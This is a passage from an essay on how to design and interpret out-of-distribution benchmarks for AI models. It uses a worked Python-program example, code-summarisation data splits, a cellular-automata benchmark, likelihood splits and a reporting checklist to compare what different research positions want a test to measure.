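Goel describes generalisation as "a continuous spectrum" and proposes asking how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen, instead of whether a test is out-of-distribution. A misspelled question differs slightly from the training data, and an altered rule of arithmetic differs more. He thinks the same is true of people, who adapt very well to changes in their physical surroundings, for which evolution prepared them, but much less well to new mathematics.

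A spectrum of unfamiliarity describes large models more accurately than a line between two kinds of data, but it doesn't give evaluators a way to measure distance. Zhao and colleagues' measure, Δ, reaches its maximum as soon as training and test share no examples, so it doesn't distinguish a slightly new question from a completely new one. Apparent distance can also mislead. The reward models, for example, worked on Spanish but not on plain English questions about popular misconceptions. The objection from learnability still applies to a spectrum, because the data can support one answer less and less along it, until they support none.

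Goel concludes, without relying on a measure of distance, that fixed benchmarks are "dead", even when their makers keep adding new questions. He argues that developers can prepare for any kind of question that someone can describe. He would rather measure how quickly a system learns from interacting with something new.

Geiger and colleagues object that it is unfair to ask questions whose answers the training data leave open. In an interactive game, the answer is open for every player at the start, but the player can find it out. If a door might open with a key or a lever, a model that doesn't know which can try both. The designer doesn't have to guess what the model learned in pretraining, but must make sure the game reveals what the player needs. A failure then shows that the model did not look for the evidence or did not use it.

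Epoch AI already has a small test of learning from practice, EBR-bench, in which a model plays a board game ten times and evaluators check whether it improves. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially. One game is a narrow basis for conclusions about learning in general, and developers could train models to improve over ten plays of a board game, as they can for anything else someone describes.

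Ordinary contamination, where a model has already seen the answers, inflates its score on a fixed test but can lower its score on a test that measures improvement. Suppose one model has read strategy guides for the game and goes from 70 points to 75 over ten rounds, while another has never heard of it and goes from 30 to 60. The second model has learned more, although the first still plays better. Reading the guides raised the first model's opening score and left it less to learn, so any error in measuring its ability to learn would be an underestimate.

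## What a benchmark should measure under each position

A model that has read the strategy guides may play a board game better than one that learns faster from practice. Whoever designs the benchmark has to decide which of them should come out ahead. Much of the disagreement about OOD tests is likewise between people who want to know different things:

- Geiger and colleagues want to know whether a method can learn a rule from the evidence it receives.
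- McCoy, Linzen and others who study inductive bias want to know what a learner assumes when the evidence runs out.
- Koh and colleagues want to know whether a model will work where people use it.
- Bowman and Dahl want to know how good a model is within a defined domain.

*The true test dataset for a generalised task* uses the example of a model trained on Python programs, which shows how different the resulting benchmarks would be. Suppose the model describes what a program does by stating what it will print. Anyone can check the answer by running the program.

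### Learning a rule from the evidence

Nobody can list everything a Python program might do, so a provably fair test needs a miniature version of the language. Suppose its variables hold only whole numbers from 0 to 9, arithmetic wraps around from 9 to 0 (so 7 + 5 gives 2), and programs can only add, subtract, multiply, store and print. Each of the three arithmetic operations then has 100 possible pairs of inputs. The training programs cover all 300 cases and show the value of every variable after every line, which would be enough for a table-filling learner like Geiger and colleagues'. The test programs combine the same operations in new orders.

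The table-filler also serves as the baseline, and it should score 100 percent. If another model scores 60 percent, missing evidence can't be the reason. Its score on the training programs helps to explain the failure. If that is also about 60 percent, the model failed to fit the training data. If it is 99 percent, the model fit the data in a way that doesn't carry over. The model has still learned something, perhaps how to add but not how to multiply, since choosing digits at random would score only 10 percent. These scores don't show how the model would do on real Python.

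### What the learner assumes

To study a model's assumptions, the designer deliberately leaves evidence out of the training data. In Python, the // operator divides and rounds down, so 7 // 2 is 3 and −7 // 2 is −4. Someone who had seen it used only with positive numbers could equally well conclude that it drops whatever follows the decimal point, which would make −7 // 2 equal to −3. The training programs therefore use // only with positive numbers, but they also add and subtract negative numbers so that these are not new to the model. The test then includes −7 // 2 and similar cases. The model must be trained from scratch or pretrained on data without such cases, because any Python manual gives the answer.

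A benchmark can compare the model with people who have never programmed and who see the same programs and outputs. It can also compare the model with one of the same design whose training included negative division, to check that the design can learn to round down.

A score of 60 percent here means that the model rounded down 60 percent of the time, so it is not really an accuracy. If the designer trained ten copies, and six always rounded down while four always dropped the decimals, copies of this design can learn either rule and are slightly more likely to learn to round down. If every copy rounded down in 60 percent of cases, none learned a consistent rule. If 60 percent of the people rounded down too, the model resembles them on average, although 40 percent of the answers from each would be wrong under Python's rule.

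The designer can also measure how much evidence a learner needs before it picks the intended rule. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* measures this with images in which a facial expression and a written word usually agree. The mix rate is the share of images in the dataset where they disagree. The benchmark's two scores are the lowest mix rate at which a method gets more than 90 percent of the test images right on both the expression and the text, and the method's average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30 percent. In the Python example, the designer would add programs that divide negative numbers, a few at a time, and count how many the model needs before it reliably answers −4.

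### Working where people will use it

A company that wants a model to describe its staff's programs has no reason to restrict the training data, and training on every Python manual makes the model more useful. The test should be a random sample of the company's programs, in whatever languages the staff use.

How to draw this sample depends on how the company will use the model. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, study a similar task, in which a model writes a comment explaining a piece of Java code. They imagine a developer called Alice and match each way of splitting the data to something she might want:

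- Alice has commented part of her project and wants the model to do the rest. A random split of code from many projects fits this case.
- Alice has written no comments, so the model can learn only from other people's projects. The test projects must then be absent from the training data.
- Alice uses the model as she writes. It can have learned only from older code, so all the test code must be newer than all the training code.

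Of 18 earlier papers, 15 had used the random split and none had split the code by date. The choice of split makes a large difference to BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the wording matches a human's comment. In results from slides by Nie, a transformer scored 65.6 after training on a random split and 56.3 after training only on older code. In another comparison, it scored 56.1 after training on older code and 14.3 after training only on other projects. Within each comparison, the test items and the amount of training data were the same. These networks are small and old, and a current model trained on a great deal of code would probably lose less on an unfamiliar project. But if Alice had written no comments, she could have learned almost nothing from the score of 65.6. Nie and colleagues also found that changing the split sometimes changed which of two models scored higher.

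If the company tests the model on 1,000 randomly chosen programs and the model describes 60 percent of them correctly, its accuracy on all such programs is probably between 57 and 63 percent. Whether that is useful depends on what the company does now. If a programmer can describe 95 percent of the programs correctly in a few minutes each, the model may be useless. If nobody has time to describe them and a wrong description does little harm, the model may be worth having. The company can't tell from the score whether the errors come from unfamiliar code or from code that is hard for any model.

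### Quality within a domain

Bowman and Dahl would have the designer define a domain, such as Python scripts of up to fifty lines that process spreadsheets, and draw both the training and the test programs from it. Experts would check that the test covers everything such scripts commonly do. The designer would then compare the model with skilled programmers and with other models trained on the same data.

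A score of 60 percent is then an average over the domain, and it depends on the mix of easy and hard items. A model that gets every easy script right and every hard one wrong scores 60 percent if 60 percent of the scripts are easy, and 30 percent if only 30 percent are. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined this mix in 25 popular benchmarks. It estimated each item's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, based on which models solved it. In ten of the benchmarks, items would have to move by at least a tenth of the scale on average to be evenly spread.

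Designers who know what mix of difficulty users will meet should match it in the benchmark, and an even spread is only a default for those who don't. If a benchmark has no items within some range of difficulty, a model can improve a great deal in that range without any change in its score.

### Recording what a test is for

Hupkes and colleagues devised a taxonomy, known as GenBench, that records a study's purpose along with its method. It has five axes:

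| Axis | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why anyone runs the test | Practical use; comparison with people; whether the model learned the intended task; fairness |
| Generalisation type | What has to carry over | New combinations of parts; grammatical structure; tasks; languages; domains; robustness to shortcuts |
| Shift type | What changes | The inputs; the rule; both; several shifts at once; a shift that nobody has checked |
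| Shift source | Where the difference comes from | Naturally different data; natural data split artificially; natural data with a generated part; entirely generated data |
| Shift locus | Which stages differ | Training and test; fine-tuning and test; pretraining and later training; pretraining and test; several of these |

Researchers can mark their experiments on a small evaluation card, made on GenBench's website, and print it in their paper. For the miniature Python, the card would show that the experiment tests whether the model learned the intended task, requires it to handle new combinations, and uses generated data whose inputs change between training and test. The card for the company's test would show a practical motivation, naturally different data, and a shift between pretraining and test. The spreadsheet benchmark would not get a card, because the taxonomy covers only tests with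 a shift.

Filling in a card can expose a mismatch between an experiment's motivation and its data. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers, and more than 20 percent of the practically motivated ones used artificially split or entirely generated data. They doubt that researchers can learn much about practical use from such experiments. They also found that a growing share of shifts went unchecked, mainly, they think, because outsiders can't inspect large training collections.

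But the cards don't record whether the training data determine the answers, so Geiger and colleagues' fair test would get nearly the same card as the De Morgan experiment they call unfair. The taxonomy also doesn't record how large a shift is, which Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Grading the distance

Some benchmarks do measure how far each test item is from the training data. Lžičař (2025), in *CELLARC*, uses cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that all change at once. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours'. In each puzzle, a model sees five rows and what they turned into, then has to predict what a sixth row will become. Since the rule works on short windows of cells, one can calculate

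coverage = windows in the sixth row that also occur in the examples / all windows in the sixth row.

Suppose the sixth row has 20 windows, 15 of which occur in the examples. Coverage is then 75 percent, and a learner that keeps a table of windows can fill in 15 cells with certainty. That learner can't determine the other five, though one that assumes only the sum of the colours matters might work them out. Coverage therefore turns Geiger and colleagues' yes-or-no definition of fairness into a matter of degree.

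The benchmark has one test set that resembles the training puzzles and another with lower coverage and more chaotic rules. The table gives the percentage of cells that each method got right:

| Method | Similar puzzles (%) | Harder puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 29.7 | 17.6 |
| The most common colour in every cell | 50.4 | 28.2 |
| Table of windows | 52.5 | 29.8 |
| Small transformer | 58.0 | 32.4 |
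| GPT-5 (on 100 puzzles of each kind) | 62.3 | 48.1 |

On the similar puzzles, a score of 60 percent would be less than ten points better than painting the whole row in one colour. That method learns nothing about the rule, yet its score falls by 22 points on the harder puzzles, compared with about 26 for the transformer. Most of the transformer's drop may therefore come from colours that are harder to guess rather than from the puzzles' distance from the examples. A cleaner test would lower the coverage and keep everything else the same.

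Ordinary language has no fixed windows to count, so Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable each item in a dataset was. They put the least probable items in the test set and the rest in training. On Spider, the dataset of database questions, T5's accuracy was 78.6 percent with a random split and 66.0 percent with this one. Long questions tend to be less probable. When they split the questions separately at each length, accuracy was 71.3 percent, so length explains about two fifths of the drop.

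Godbole and Jia took two of the earlier objections into account. They swapped examples until every basic element of the test queries also occurred in training, though that doesn't guarantee that the training data show how to combine them. They also checked whether the split was biased against GPT-2, the model used to produce it, since filtering by a model's mistakes creates that bias. GPT-2 scored 8.8 points below T5 on the new split and 9.3 points below it on the random one, so the new split put it at no special disadvantage.

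A designer could rank Python programs in the same way and report accuracy for each tenth of the ranking, from the most ordinary programs to the strangest. This would show any sudden drop in accuracy, which a single average would not. But a strange program, such as one that adds 2 and 3 using variables with absurd names, can have an obvious answer. And a program that prints −7 // 2 looks ordinary, although a learner that has divided only positive numbers can't know the answer.

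### Testing for many users at once

Suppose the model's developer has many customers and wants to know the model's accuracy for each. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out how many test items the developer needs. Let m be the number of customers, ε the largest acceptable error in any estimate, and δ the acceptable chance that at least one estimate's error exceeds ε.

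If the customers' programs have nothing in common, the developer has to test for each customer separately. The number of items grows in proportion to m/ε², so a hundred customers require ten times as many items as ten customers.

If the customers' programs overlap, the developer can draw one shared pool of test programs and reweight the results. A program that is twice as common at one customer as it is in the pool counts double in that customer's estimate. The number of items that is enough then grows in proportion to

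(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε².

V measures how badly the best possible pool fits the customers' mixes. For example, if each customer uses half the kinds of program in the pool, all equally often, V is at most 1. If V stays the same and δ is 5 percent, going from ten customers to a hundred raises the cost by only about 43 percent.

The developer can make this saving only if it knows how common each kind of program is at each customer. The method also gives no guarantee for a customer whose programs are missing from the pool, such as one that writes Java when the pool is all Python. For the company in the earlier example, using a sample of its own programs is still simplest.

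The theory also limits what a test score can prove about whether a model has learned a rule. Suppose a program accepts any of about 4.3 billion numbers, and the model describes its output wrongly for a block of just 1,000 of them. A million random tests would have only about a one in five chance of hitting that block. There is a proof that no cleverer way of choosing tests solves this problem in general if testers can see only the model's answers. They can do better if they know which kinds of mistakes the model can make. For instance, if every wrong rule it could have learned would fail on half of all inputs, ten random tests would almost certainly expose the error. The claim that a model has learned a rule completely therefore needs an assumption about the learner as well as a high score.

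### What a report should state

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation and found 22 recurring concerns, many of which institutional checklists for researchers don't cover. For an OOD test, a short list would go a long way:

| What to state | Who asks for it | In the Python example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim tested | Everyone | "Describes short spreadsheet scripts", not "understands code" |
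| The shift, and why it matters | Mainly people who will use the model | Newer programs, because staff will keep writing them |
| Evidence that the training data determine the answer, or that people agree on it | Geiger and colleagues for the first, students of inductive bias for the second | The table-filler's perfect score, or what people said about −7 // 2 |
| The data used to choose settings | People who compare methods | Whether anyone looked at results on the test programs |
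| Known training exposure | Geiger and colleagues, and students of inductive bias | Whether pretraining included Python manuals |
| The same model's scores on ordinary and shifted tests | Users, and people who compare methods | Accuracy on old and new programs |

Agreement about the task needs checking even where it seems obvious. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people who work on language technology to rate how well defined various tasks were, on a scale from 1 to 6. The sample was narrow, since most respondents were academic researchers. Of eight tasks, they rated natural language inference the least well defined, with an average of 3.93, and machine translation the best defined, with 5.26. Some of the best-known OOD failures are on inference, and part of the argument over them may be about what "entails" should mean.

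Some of these demands can't be met by the same test item, because an item with a settled answer can't show what a learner does when there isn't one. A benchmark can include both kinds of item, but it should score them separately, because an average of the two would have no clear meaning.

Researchers also disagree about how to choose hyperparameters. Godbole and Jia use some of the rare examples, because they think researchers otherwise underestimate how well models can generalise. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject results obtained this way. The company can side with Godbole and Jia if it has labelled programs of its own to spare, since it would use them to tune the model anyway. Anyone who wants to know how well a method works in conditions that nobody has sampled has to side with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

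How much someone needs to know about a model's training data also depends on their purpose. A researcher who studies assumptions needs a model whose training data are completely known, which usually means a small one, while the company wants the best model available, regardless of what it was trained on.

Stating the shift also makes it easier for developers to prepare for it, as they did with VQA-CP. The designer could keep the description private until the results are in and publish it with them. Readers could then judge whether the test was reasonable, but the next test would need a new shift.
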